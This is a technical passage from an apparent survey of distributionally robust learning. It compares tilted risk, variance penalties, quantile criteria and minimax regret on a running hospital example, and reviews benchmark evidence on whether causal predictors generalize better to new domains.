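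Li and colleagues also allow a separate tilt within each group, and one of their experiments shows why it matters whether a method emphasizes groups or individual losses. They trained classifiers on HIV-1 data in which the rare class was outnumbered 20 to 1. ERM classified 50.3% of rare cases correctly, and minimizing a superquantile of individual losses raised this to 62.1%. Tilting the two classes upward (t = 50) and the individual losses within them downward (t = −2) gave 83.6%. After 30% of the labels were randomly reshuffled, the three figures were 24.0%, 25.2% and 77.8%. A method that emphasizes large individual losses will also emphasize mislabeled examples, while averages over a class are less sensitive to them. The comparison gives tilting an advantage, though, because the superquantile method did not use the class labels to form groups.

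Another experiment used data from 23 vehicle sensors, each treated as a group. Ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 85.3%, but 42.1% on the worst tenth of sensors. Tilting with t = 0.1 left the average at 85.3% and raised accuracy on the worst tenth to 70.7%. The model was tested on the same sensors it was trained on, and the worst tenth is only about two sensors.

A test on new tasks is closer to domain generalization. After training on other sine waves, the learner had to fit a new one from a few of its points. Training for the average gave a mean error of 1.23 and an error of 5.16 on the worst tenth of tasks. Training for the worst case gave 1.25 and 4.85, and tilting with t = 2 gave 1.14 and 4.29. Li and colleagues attribute the weaker results of worst-case training to the difficulty of optimizing a maximum over 5,000 tasks.

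Tilting the loss did not reduce average performance in either experiment, partly because of how Li and colleagues chose t. They tried values from 0.1 to 200 on validation data and picked the one that helped the worst groups most without reducing mean performance.

### Theory for the opposite tilt

Later theory mostly concerns negative t. In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) bound the gap between the tilted loss on n training samples and the true average loss. Losses can be unbounded, as long as the average of loss^(1+ε) is finite for some ε between 0 and 1. If t approaches zero at the right rate as n grows, the gap shrinks like n^(−ε/(1+ε)), which is 1/√n when losses have a finite second moment (ε = 1). They also derive guarantees for training data with outliers and use their bounds to choose t from the data.

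Negative tilt makes this possible because it keeps exp(tℓ) between 0 and 1 however large the loss is. The guarantees apply to estimating average risk from unreliable data. They do not support using a positive tilt, which lets the exponentials grow without limit, to protect against bad domains.

### How the tail decides

The running example shows what can go wrong. With weight b, the tilted risk over the whole distribution of hospitals is

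2(1 − b)² + (1/t)·log E[exp(t·b²·s)].

If s is log-normal, this expectation is infinite for every positive t and every b other than 0. Only the causal predictor has a finite tilted risk, so even t = 0.001 selects the same predictor as the unrestricted worst case. The adversary gains about b²x by moving the weight to hospitals with s near some large x, while the divergence grows only like (log x)²/2. For large enough x, the gain exceeds the divergence penalty, however large its coefficient.

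An exponential distribution with mean 1 has a lighter tail than the log-normal. The divergence then grows in proportion to x, and the tilted risk is finite when b² < 1/t. The best b falls gradually, from 0.67 at t = 0 to 0.57 at t = 1 and 0.37 at t = 5. The predictor at t = 5 is almost the same as the 0.9-superquantile predictor, which has b = 0.38. Under the log-normal distribution, the superquantile gives b = 0.24 and the tilt gives b = 0.

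A vendor would not notice this problem in its training results, because the tilted risk of any finite set of hospitals is finite. But if the true distribution is log-normal, the chosen b drifts towards 0 as the vendor adds hospitals, so it depends on the number of hospitals as well as on t.

### Penalizing the variance of risk

Risk extrapolation extends group DRO's set of mixtures to domains further out in the same directions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) starts from the worst case over weights that add up to 1 but may be negative, down to some limit. With training hospitals at s = 1, 2 and 4 and a limit of −1, the worst weights are −1, −1 and 3. The weighted sum of the risks is then the risk at s = 3·4 − 2 − 1 = 9, a hospital much noisier than any in training, and minimizing it gives b = 0.18.

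They found a simpler objective more stable and effective in practice. V-REx minimizes

R₁ + … + R_m + β·Var(R₁, …, R_m).

At β = 0 this is ERM with equally weighted domains, and as β grows the risks become equal. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) tightened the loose link between the two objectives by replacing the variance with the standard deviation. They prove that the mean risk plus λ standard deviations is the worst case over all weights within a distance λ of equal weights, if sufficiently negative weights are allowed. They also interpret λ in terms of a quantile. Two years later, Eastwood and colleagues published EQRM, whose objective with a Gaussian estimate has the same form with λ = Φ⁻¹(α), except that the two papers compute the standard deviation slightly differently.

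This link also relates β to α, but only for one predictor at a time. Eastwood and colleagues equate the two objectives by setting β = m·Φ⁻¹(α)/σ̂, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of that predictor's training risks. The objectives then have equal values at that predictor, but they still have different minimizers. A small percentage change in σ̂ changes the variance by about twice that percentage, so V-REx gives the same predictor as Gaussian EQRM at half the β from the formula. With the three training hospitals and α = 0.9, Gaussian EQRM gives b = 0.32. The formula gives β = 24.9 for this predictor, but V-REx gives b = 0.32 at β = 12.5.

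Interpreting λ as a quantile level is only as accurate as the Gaussian assumption. For log-normal s, the mean plus 1.28 standard deviations is 4.4, above the true 0.9-quantile of 3.6, so the penalty is too conservative at that level. At the 0.99 level it is not conservative enough, because the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations is 6.7 and the true quantile is 10.2.

### Making good domains worse

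A learner can reduce the variance of risk by lowering the high risks or by raising the low ones. Suppose predictor A has risks of 1 and 3 in two hospitals, and predictor B has a risk of 3 in both. A is never worse than B, but V-REx ranks B above A whenever β is greater than 2. Gaussian EQRM at α = 0.9 also ranks B above A, because B's score is 3 and A's is 3.81, and lower is better. Both criteria therefore violate the first condition for coherence, a condition that true quantiles, superquantiles and tilted risks all satisfy.

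Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method may raise the risk in the best domains, but argue that this can be necessary, for instance to stop a model from relying on color in the colored-digit task. This argument works when the risks differ because of an unstable feature. But they can also differ because outcomes are harder to predict in one hospital than in another, and we can't tell from the risks alone which explanation is right. The 2020 preprint of the paper, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*, says that when outcomes are harder to predict in some domains, the method can force equally bad predictions in all of them.

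The preprint tests V-REx and IRM on simulated data with the same causal structure as the running example. When only the noise in the effects of Y varied between domains, the squared error in the estimated weights on those effects was 0.008 for V-REx and 0.001 for IRM. When the noise in Y varied instead, the error was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM. On three standard image collections, the accuracies of V-REx and ERM were within a point of each other, despite the large gain on colored digits.

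### Comparing the settings

The table applies each criterion to the running example with log-normal s. For V-REx, it uses the mean risk plus the variance, which corresponds to β = m.

| Criterion | Setting | b | What must be finite | Same predictor if losses are rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile | α = 0.9 | 0.36 | nothing | yes |
| Superquantile | α = 0.9 | 0.24 | mean risk | yes |
| Mean plus λ standard deviations | λ = 1.28 | 0.31 | variance of risk | yes |
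| V-REx | β = m | 0.39 | variance of risk | no |
| Tilted risk | any t > 0 | 0 | mean of exp(t × risk) | no |

If a vendor switches to a severity scale with units half as large, every squared error becomes four times as large. The vendor must then divide t and β by four to get the same predictor, whereas α and λ keep their meaning. A value of t that worked for one task is therefore little guide to the right value for another task with a different loss.

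A tilted risk gives an upper bound on every quantile of risk. The α-quantile is at most the tilted risk plus log(1/(1 − α))/t. Li and colleagues call the lowest such bound over all t the *entropic value at risk*, and it is never lower than the superquantile. With exponential s and t = 5, the best predictor has a tilted risk of 1.02, so its 0.9-quantile is at most 1.48, compared with a true quantile of 1.11 and a superquantile of 1.25. The vendor can use this bound to promise a level of risk that most hospitals will not exceed, but the bound is looser than a direct estimate of the quantile and requires a finite tilted risk.

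Tilting is the easiest of these criteria to optimize at moderate settings, because the objective is smooth and every domain contributes to each step. Convergence slows as t grows, though Li and colleagues needed at most twice as many iterations as ERM for the values of t they tested. With twenty training hospitals, a superquantile at α = 0.9 uses only two at each step, so its updates are noisier. V-REx is simple to compute but sensitive to when the penalty is applied. A strong penalty pushes a network towards a constant prediction if the network hasn't yet learned useful features. Once the network has memorized the training data, the risks are all near zero, so penalizing their variance has almost no effect.

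## The case for minimizing worst-case regret

Risk can be higher in one hospital than in another simply because outcomes there are harder to predict. That difficulty adds a constant to the hospital's risk. The constant doesn't change which predictor minimizes average risk, but it can change which one minimizes worst-case risk.

Suppose one of the three training hospitals (s = 1, 2 and 4) records severity carelessly, adding an independent error of variance 5 to its recorded Y. Every predictor's risk rises by 5 there, so this hospital has the highest risk for any b between 0 and 1. Group DRO then picks the best weight for that hospital alone, which is 0.67 if its s is 1, 0.50 if it is 2, and 0.33 if it is 4. The quality of one hospital's records therefore determines the predictor for all three, even though it doesn't affect how useful X2 is.

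Regret removes the added constant, because no predictor could have avoided it. The *minimax-regret rule* is

minimize over f: max over e in E of [ Rₑ(f) − min over g of Rₑ(g) ],

where g ranges over all allowed predictors. For the three hospitals it gives b = 0.47, whichever of them keeps poor records. The largest regret is then 0.11, compared with 0.33 for b = 0.33 and 0.67 for b = 0.67.

### Savage's objection to minimax risk

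The minimax-regret rule goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, who discussed Wald's work in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Savage called plain minimax "ultrapessimistic" because it can lead people to act as if they knew nothing, however much relevant evidence they have. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) gives the example of choosing between two medical treatments after a randomized trial. In the worst case, both treatments always fail however the trial data are used, so minimax gives no reason to look at the data. Regret is zero in that case because neither treatment would have helped, so the minimax-regret rule has to guard against cases where the treatments differ. In this setting, choosing the treatment that did better in the trial closely approximates the rule.

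Minimizing worst-case regret does not always avoid this pessimism. *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism* (Parmigiani, 1992) gives an example where it affects minimax regret but not plain minimax. Savage later turned against minimax rules in general, and *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) lists them among "ill-founded frequentistic devices".

### Low worst-case risk without low regret

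*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows that minimizing worst-case risk does not guarantee low regret in every domain. In its counterexample, the outcome is always 0.1 in one domain, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in the other. The learner must make the same prediction in both domains, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error.

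| Prediction | Risk, constant outcome | Risk, random outcome | Highest risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimax regret selects 0.3, and minimax risk selects 0.6. The higher value lowers the risk by 0.03 in the random domain, where most of the risk is unavoidable, but raises it by 0.21 in the domain where good predictions are possible.

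Agarwal and Zhang also analyze how well a learner can apply the rule with n training samples. They assume that each possible test distribution reweights the training distribution without making any case more than B times as likely. The learned predictor's largest regret then exceeds the lowest possible value by an amount of order B/√n. For squared error and a convex class of predictors, this improves to B/n if some predictor has almost no regret in any domain. Under the same assumptions, the highest risk can approach its minimum more slowly, at a rate of about 1/√n. Regret can converge faster because the difference between two predictors' losses on the same cases varies less than either loss, since much of the noise cancels.

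Their algorithm treats the problem as a game between a learner and an adversary who sets the domain weights:

1. Start with equal weights on all domains.
2. Find the predictor with the lowest weighted average risk.
3. Multiply each domain's weight by exp(η × regret), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and average over the resulting predictors.

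Each round requires a complete training run. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* by training a separate predictor for each domain alongside the shared one. The separate predictors provide estimates of each domain's lowest achievable risk that improve during training. For convex risks, the shared predictor's error after t rounds with m domains is of order √(log(m)/t), up to logarithmic factors in t, which is close to the best possible rate.

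### The running example with s between 0 and 10

Subtracting the lowest achievable risk, 2s/(2 + s), from R(b, s) gives

regret(b, s) = (2 + s)·(b − 2/(2 + s))².

For a fixed b, the regret is a convex function of s, so it is largest at one end of the range. With s between 0 and 10, the largest regret is either 2(1 − b)² at s = 0 or 12(b − 1/6)² at s = 10. As b rises from 1/6 to 1, the first falls and the second grows, so the largest regret is lowest where they are equal, at b ≈ 0.41.

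| Predictor | b | Risk at s = 0 | Risk at s = 1 | Risk at s = 10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimax risk | 0.17 | 1.39 | 1.42 | 1.67 | 1.39 |
| Minimax regret | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 2.37 | 0.70 |

The minimax-risk predictor minimizes risk at hospitals with s = 10, regardless of its risk at the others. Its largest regret, 1.39, occurs at s = 0, where X2 reveals Y exactly and a predictor with b = 1 would make no errors. The minimax-regret predictor minimizes average risk when 29% of hospitals have s = 10 and the others have s = 0. It is therefore a compromise between the two extremes, although the vendor supplied no probabilities.

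For s between 0 and a bound S, the minimax-regret weight is √(2/(2 + S)), the square root of the minimax-risk weight, so it falls by a smaller factor as S grows. Raising S from 10 to 100 lowers the minimax-risk weight from 0.17 to 0.02, but the minimax-regret weight only from 0.41 to 0.14. But unlike the minimax-risk weight, the minimax-regret weight also depends on the easiest hospitals, so a vendor who uses regret has to justify both ends of the range. If s ranges from 1 to 10 instead of 0 to 10, the minimax-regret weight falls from 0.41 to 0.33.

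If s has no upper bound, both rules select the causal predictor, so subtracting unavoidable risk does not change the choice. That predictor's regret is 4/(2 + s), which never exceeds 2, while the regret of any other b grows without limit as s increases.

### Three risks and one guarantee

Freni and colleagues apply the minimax idea to three measures of a predictor's performance in a domain:

- *Squared error* is E[(Y − f(X))²].
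- *Negative reward* is the squared error minus E[Y²], the error from always predicting zero.
- *Regret* is defined as above, with squared error as the risk.

They assume that Y = fₑ(X) + noise in domain e, where the noise has mean zero and variance σₑ² for every X. The squared error of a predictor f is then σₑ² + E[(fₑ(X) − f(X))²]. If fₑ is an allowed predictor, the lowest achievable error is σₑ², so the regret is

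E[(fₑ(X) − f(X))²].

The noise variance cancels in the regret but not in the squared error. If one domain is noisy enough, the predictor that minimizes worst-case squared error is that domain's own fₑ.

Negative reward also removes the noise variance, because E[Y²] contains it too. But it compares a predictor with a very weak alternative instead of the best one. In the running example, E[Y²] is 3 for every s, so minimizing the highest negative reward gives the same b as minimizing the highest risk.

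Group DRO's guarantee for mixtures of the training domains carries over to regret. A predictor's risk on a mixture is the weighted average of its risks on the component domains. The lowest achievable risk on the mixture is at least the weighted average of the lowest achievable risks on those domains, because the same predictor must be used for all of them. The predictor's regret on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of its regrets on the domains, and so at most the largest of them.

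Freni and colleagues show that, under regret, extending the guarantee to new domains whose fₑ is a weighted average of those in training no longer requires equal noise in every domain. It still requires the inputs to have the same distribution in every domain and the set of allowed predictors to include these averages. Under these conditions, the regret guarantee holds even for a new hospital that is noisier than any in training, although the risk there will be higher.

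### Adapting a random forest

A regression tree divides the input space into regions, called leaves, and predicts one constant in each. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random resample of the data. In an ordinary tree, the constant is the mean outcome of the training cases in the leaf, so each constant can be set separately. If the tree instead minimizes the maximum risk over domains, the best constant in one leaf depends on which domain has the highest risk overall, and therefore on the constants in the other leaves.

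Freni and colleagues keep the leaves of an ordinary forest and recompute all the constants in each tree together to minimize the highest squared error in any training domain. To minimize worst-case regret instead, they subtract from each domain's error an estimate of the lowest error achievable there. Both problems are convex, so standard solvers can handle them. In one simulation, recomputing the constants lowered the highest squared error across domains from 24.88 to 16.75, close to the lowest possible value of 16.58, and raised the average from 12.82 to 13.65. Choosing the leaves to reduce the highest error as well gave 16.54 but took 39 seconds instead of one.

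In another simulation, the squared distance between the learned function and the true minimax solution was 2.25 for the adapted forest, 6.97 for an ordinary forest and 11.88 for group DRO with a neural network. These figures are for the squared-error version, so they support the algorithm but not the use of regret. The regret version had a lower maximum regret than an ordinary forest when the input distributions differed between domains. But the noise level was the same in every domain, so the simulation did not test the main advantage of regret.

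The real-data test used house values in 20,640 California neighborhoods from the 1990 census. Freni and colleagues divided the 25 largest counties into five groups of neighboring counties, trained on four groups and recorded the highest squared error among the five counties in the remaining group.

| Held-out group | Ordinary forest | Adapted, squared error | Adapted, negative reward | Adapted, regret |
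|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1.27 | 1.18 | 2.30 | 1.45 |
| II | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| III | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.68 | 0.95 |
| IV | 0.79 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| V | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.06 | 0.55 |

The squared-error version had the lowest error in four groups and was significantly better than the ordinary forest in three. It also beat the ordinary forest on 126 of 200 random sets of five test counties. The regret version beat the ordinary forest only in group II. The comparison favors the squared-error version because that version is trained to minimize the measure used in the test.

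House values in group II's counties are relatively easy to predict, while those in some other counties, such as San Francisco and Marin, are hard to predict wherever the training data come from. These hard counties can dominate training when a forest is trained to minimize the highest squared error. In group II, that forest did worse than the ordinary forest, and the forest trained to minimize the highest regret did best. This result is consistent with the argument for regret, but it comes from one group of five counties.

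### Dependence on the other options

Regret compares a predictor with the best alternative, so its value depends on which alternatives are allowed. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three predictors. The version shown here uses 0.55 for one predictor's risk, which they describe only as slightly above 0.5.

| Predictor | Risk in domain 1 | Risk in domain 2 | Largest regret | Largest regret without A |
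|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | – |
| B | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Minimax regret selects B, even though C is much better in domain 2 and almost as good in domain 1. Agarwal and Zhang say that C, the minimax-risk choice, is arguably the right one. If the vendor drops A, which it would not have chosen anyway, minimax regret switches from B to C.

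The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He argued that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Manski replies that violating this principle matters only if it leads to worse outcomes, and that the rule never needs to select an option that another one matches or beats in every case. In the example, A's presence is also informative because it shows that zero risk is possible in domain 1, but this does not help a vendor who must use one predictor in both domains, since A is very poor in domain 2.

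Choosing the class of predictors matters more in practice than removing one predictor from it. If the vendor allows only predictors based on X1, the causal predictor has zero regret in every hospital, and regret no longer includes the accuracy lost by ignoring X2. "Unavoidable" risk also depends on which features a hospital records. Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* that recording additional tests for the same patients can lower the best achievable loss but cannot raise it, provided that the model is able to ignore them. In a hospital that records few tests, poor predictions therefore count as unavoidable even if ordering more tests would improve them.

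### Estimating the lowest achievable risk

To compute regret, the learner needs an estimate of the lowest achievable risk in every training domain. An error that is the same in all domains does not change the solution, but unequal errors do. Suppose the training hospitals have s = 0 and s = 10, and the vendor estimates the second hospital's lowest achievable risk as 1.17 when it is 1.67. This overstates that hospital's regret by 0.5, so b falls from 0.41 to 0.34 and the true largest regret rises from 0.70 to 0.87.

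Konti and colleagues estimate these values by nested cross-validation. For each group of patients, they hold out part of the data, use the rest to choose and train a model, and measure its loss on the held-out part. They repeat this for every part and average the results. Because an estimate that is too high would understate the group's regret, they usually subtract a margin for sampling error. This margin can be large for small groups. For a Swiss hospital with 123 patients, it reduced the estimate from 0.237 to 0.027, so almost all of that hospital's loss counted as regret.

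In an experiment where this hospital and three others each used different features, their method had a largest regret of 0.219, compared with 0.178 to 0.201 for four alternatives, and they consider the unreliable estimates a likely reason. The method did better on a national health survey with 17,005 participants, where they gave three groups different features so that the lowest achievable losses would differ. Its largest regret there was 0.278, compared with 0.299 to 0.373 for the alternatives. The method also encourages the groups to share what they learn, so regret alone does not explain either result. Both experiments tested on new patients from the training groups, not on new hospitals.

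Adding knowledge about the new domain can also make the largest regret hard to minimize. In *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023) study predictors for a domain with inputs but no outcomes yet. They show that minimizing the largest regret becomes NP-hard when the prior information consists of general convex constraints, so no efficient general algorithm is known. They instead use negative reward, which, like regret, removes the noise variance but remains efficient to optimize.

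### Low regret with high risk

A predictor can have low regret in a hospital and still be too inaccurate to use there. In the running example, the minimax-regret predictor has a risk of 2.37 at s = 10, compared with 1.67 for the minimax-risk predictor and 2.00 for the causal one. It is worse than the causal predictor in every hospital with s above 7.8. If a risk above 2 is dangerous for patients, the minimax-regret predictor is unsafe at s = 10, even though the best predictor for that hospital would still have a risk of 1.67.

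The vendor can set a limit on risk and minimize regret within it. If the risk must not exceed 2 in any hospital with s up to 10, b can be at most 1/3. At b = 1/3, the largest regret is 0.89, compared with 0.70 without the limit and 1.39 for the minimax-risk predictor.

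## Which shifts real predictors meet

How much accuracy a vendor should give up in ordinary hospitals depends on how many hospitals differ greatly from them. Suppose all training hospitals in the running example have s = 1. In these hospitals, the predictor with b = 2/3 has a risk of 0.67, and the causal predictor has a risk of 2. The table shows how common a given change to X2 must be for the causal predictor to have the lower average risk.

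| Change to X2 in the affected hospitals | Risk of b = 2/3 there | Causal predictor better on average if the affected share exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Noise rises to s = 2 | 1.11 | never |
| Noise rises to s = 10 | 4.67 | 33% |
| Noise rises to s = 25 | 11.33 | 12.5% |
| X2 becomes independent of X1 and Y, with the same variance | 4.22 | 37.5% |
| X2 falls with Y instead of rising | 7.78 | 19% |

A vendor can usually do better than both predictors by giving X2 a smaller positive weight. In the last row, ignoring X2 completely gives the lowest average risk only if the relation reverses in half of all hospitals. Vendors who minimize a high quantile or a superquantile hedge against rarer changes, but they still need to know roughly how rare those changes are.

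### Sixteen tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested causal features on 16 tabular classification tasks. The tasks include predicting income, unemployment, voting, diabetes, sepsis and death in hospital. Fourteen come from TableShift, a benchmark for distribution shift, and each divides naturally into domains. For diabetes, the domains are racial groups.

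After consulting published research, government institutions and a medical practitioner, Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task as follows:

- *Causal* features almost certainly affect the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.
- *Arguably causal* features include all the causal ones. They also include features that the target may affect in return, and features that plausibly but not certainly affect the target.
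- *Anti-causal* features are almost certainly effects of the target, and an effect in the other direction is hard to argue.

Education and former smoking are causal features for diabetes. Obesity is only arguably causal, because it raises the risk of diabetes but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure is anti-causal. The strict rule left few causal features: 4 of 25 for diabetes, 5 of 40 for sepsis and 5 of 7,491 for death in hospital.

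Nastl and Hardt trained boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and robustness methods, including group DRO. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, they also trained domain generalization methods and causal methods such as IRM and V-REx. They tuned each method over 50 trials and selected models by accuracy on held-out data from the training domains. They trained about 42,000 models in the main experiments.

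In all 16 tasks, the predictors that used every feature had the highest accuracy in the training domains and in the new ones, up to error bars. The gaps between feature sets varied a lot by task. In the new domain, the best predictors from each feature set were within about one percentage point of each other for diabetes, while their accuracies ranged from roughly 60% to 80% for income.

Causal predictors also did not keep their accuracy better in new domains. Nastl and Hardt call the change in accuracy between the training domains and the new domain the *shift gap*. In seven tasks, predictors with all features lost significantly less accuracy than causal predictors. The causal predictors lost less only when predicting death in hospital, where they predicted the more common outcome for everyone. They did essentially this in seven of the 16 tasks, so those comparisons mostly show that a handful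 of features was not enough to predict the target.

The five tasks with anti-causal features most closely resemble the choice between X1 and X2 in the running example. Predictors that used only anti-causal features were no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet in all five tasks, adding these features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain.

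The causal methods didn't help either, as they did no better in any of the eight tasks than standard methods trained on the arguably causal features. Algorithms that try to discover causes from data usually found none. One listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

To check whether a few misclassified features could explain the findings, Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features for each task. Some subsets clearly beat the full set in only one task, ASSISTments, which is to predict whether a student answers a question correctly. These subsets all left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception does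 not favor causal predictors.

### Missing causes

The causal predictor in the worst-case theorems uses all direct causes of the target. Nastl and Hardt's strict set probably omits some of them, and their inclusive set probably contains features that are not causes. Nastl and Hardt acknowledge that both sets only approximate the true causes. The full set could therefore give higher accuracy than the strict set either because it contains more causes or because it contains useful features that are not causes.

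Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues provide some evidence on this in *When Shift Happens* (2025), presented at ICLR 2026. They compared the same three feature sets on TableShift data. The table shows average accuracy in new domains.

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
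| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| V-REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For every method except IRM, nearly all the improvement came from moving to the arguably causal set. The remaining features added 0.3 points for boosted trees and slightly lowered the accuracy of three other methods. The accuracy of boosted trees fell between training and new domains by 11.3 points with the causal set, 8.1 with the arguably causal set and 8.2 with all features. These figures are strong evidence against using only the few features that are certainly causes, but weaker evidence about a predictor that uses all the causes. The low scores of IRM and V-REx are also hard to interpret, because the figures are averages over five random choices of settings rather than results with tuned settings.

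### Causes whose effects differ between domains

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets where they saw the largest gaps between causal and all-feature predictors: income, public health coverage and voting. They used Nastl and Hardt's plots of *concept shift*, meaning a change in how the target depends on the features. Many features in the causal and arguably causal sets had the largest shifts, including place of birth and race for income, and age for public coverage. Many of the other features had little or no shift, so using them gave a predictor information that stayed reliable in the new domain.

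Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or unmeasured variables affect both the features and the target. When features are examined one at a time, differences in the other features may also explain the result. For example, the relation between income and age alone can differ between two states because education levels differ, even if income depends on age and education together in the same way in both. In each case, the features labeled causal lack the stable relation to the target that the theorems require.

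Their synthetic experiment shows when the causal predictor would win. They generated data from

y = a·x + k·(w·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of non-causal features with fixed weights w, and the noise has variance 1. (They write s for k.) They trained linear regressions with k = 1 and tested them with k = 1 and k = −1. The regression on all features did better at k = 1, and the regression on x alone did better at k = −1.

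If x and r are independent and V is the variance of w·r, the formula gives a risk in a new domain of 1 + (1 − k)²V for the regression on all features and 1 + k²V for the regression on x. The regression on x therefore has the lower risk only when k is below 1/2, that is, when the relation has lost more than half of its strength. If k is −1 in some domains and 1 in the rest, the regression on all features has the lower average risk when fewer than a quarter of domains have k = −1.

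The experiment is an odd model of non-causal features, because r appears in the equation that generates y. If that equation is an assignment in a structural causal model, r is a direct cause of y, and changing k intervenes on the target itself. The experiment shows the harm in relying on any unstable relation, causal or not.

Nastl and Hardt largely agree with this diagnosis. They say their findings are consistent with the causal theory but suggest its assumptions seldom hold in data of this kind. This would not surprise social scientists. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

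### Hidden causes

Reddy and colleagues explain the same results by *hidden confounding*, in which an unobserved variable U affects both the features and the target. In the food-stamps task, U might be a state's economic policy, which affects both household income and who receives food stamps. If U has a different distribution in each state, the relation between the observed features and the target can also differ in every state, so there may be no invariant relation. Features that do not cause the target can then improve predictions because they carry information about U.

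In one of their simulations, Y rises with X within every domain, but U makes domains with high X have low Y on average. A regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope for Y on X, and IRM, V-REx and group DRO gave similar results. Adding summary statistics of each domain's X, such as its mean, recovered the correct direction. Adding another feature that depends on U reduced the error further.

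The simulation is convincing, but some of the other evidence is not. Reddy and colleagues measured concept shift in eight datasets as the information the domain gives about the target once the features are known. Seven of the eight values lie between 1.88 and 2.13, which is impossible for a yes-or-no target, because nothing can provide more than one bit of information about it. Their measurements of other shifts in the same data imply values between 0.02 and 0.42. Even these values would mean that the relation between features and target changed in every dataset, but in most of them by much less than reported.

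Their proof that generalization under hidden confounding requires domain-specific relations also has a gap. When X causes Y, the proof assumes that knowing Y never makes X less informative about the domain, and that knowing X never makes Y more informative about it. These two changes in mutual information are always equal, so both assumptions can hold only when both changes are zero, which is not generally true under hidden confounding.

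### Evidence that could refute a worst-case claim

Even if a predictor that uses all features beats the causal predictor in 100 new hospitals, the causal predictor may still have the lowest worst-case risk, because worst-case risk also covers hospitals that nobody has observed. If the set of possible domains is unlimited, no record of accuracy can refute the causal predictor's worst-case guarantee. Average accuracy is especially uninformative because it can be high despite a severe failure in one hospital.

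Researchers can test the assumptions behind the guarantee. If the relation between the target and all its causes differs between domains, the theorem does not apply. A drop in the causal predictor's accuracy is not enough to show such a difference, because the new domain may contain more people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Hidden causes make the test harder, since nobody can be sure that a list of causes is complete.

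Researchers can also test a guarantee that covers a limited set of domains, such as all US hospitals that keep their current ordering rules. They would measure each predictor's risk in many of these hospitals and compare predictors by their highest risk instead of their average. A single hospital where the risk exceeds the guaranteed level would disprove the guarantee.

Few studies report such comparisons. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) presents a method for separating causal from anti-causal relations. The method's average accuracy on real datasets was competitive with that of other methods, and its worst-domain accuracy was higher than that of every baseline. Supporters of invariance would expect this pattern. But methods that aim at robustness don't always achieve it. On iWildCam, IRM and group DRO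 had higher maximum risks than ERM.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on each pair of domains and found that models with higher accuracy on data like their training data usually also have higher accuracy on shifted data. When the two accuracies are plotted against each other, with one point per model, the points lie close to a rising line. This pattern, known as *accuracy on the line*, held across model types, settings, training-set sizes and training times. It was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals.

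The line is usually straight only after a *probit* transformation, which replaces each accuracy with the matching quantile of a standard normal distribution. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% is a larger step than going from 50% to 51%.

In the running example, among the predictors with b = 0, 1/3 and 2/3, those with lower risk at s = 1 also have lower risk at s = 0.25. At s = 4 there is no clear relation, and at s = 25 the order reverses. A rising line therefore suggests that the features that helped in training still help in the new domain. Many researchers have concluded that harmful *spurious correlations*, which improve accuracy in training but reduce it elsewhere, are uncommon in practice.

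### Benchmarks without harmful shifts

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, interpret the pattern differently. To test whether a predictor relies on a spurious correlation, a benchmark needs a new domain where that correlation hurts prediction. An earlier version of the argument, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), gives one such condition, which is that the correlation must reverse or become sufficiently noisy. Accuracy on the line disappears under such a condition, so a dataset that still shows it is *misspecified* as a test of robustness to spurious correlations. Their audit found that most of the leading datasets show it.

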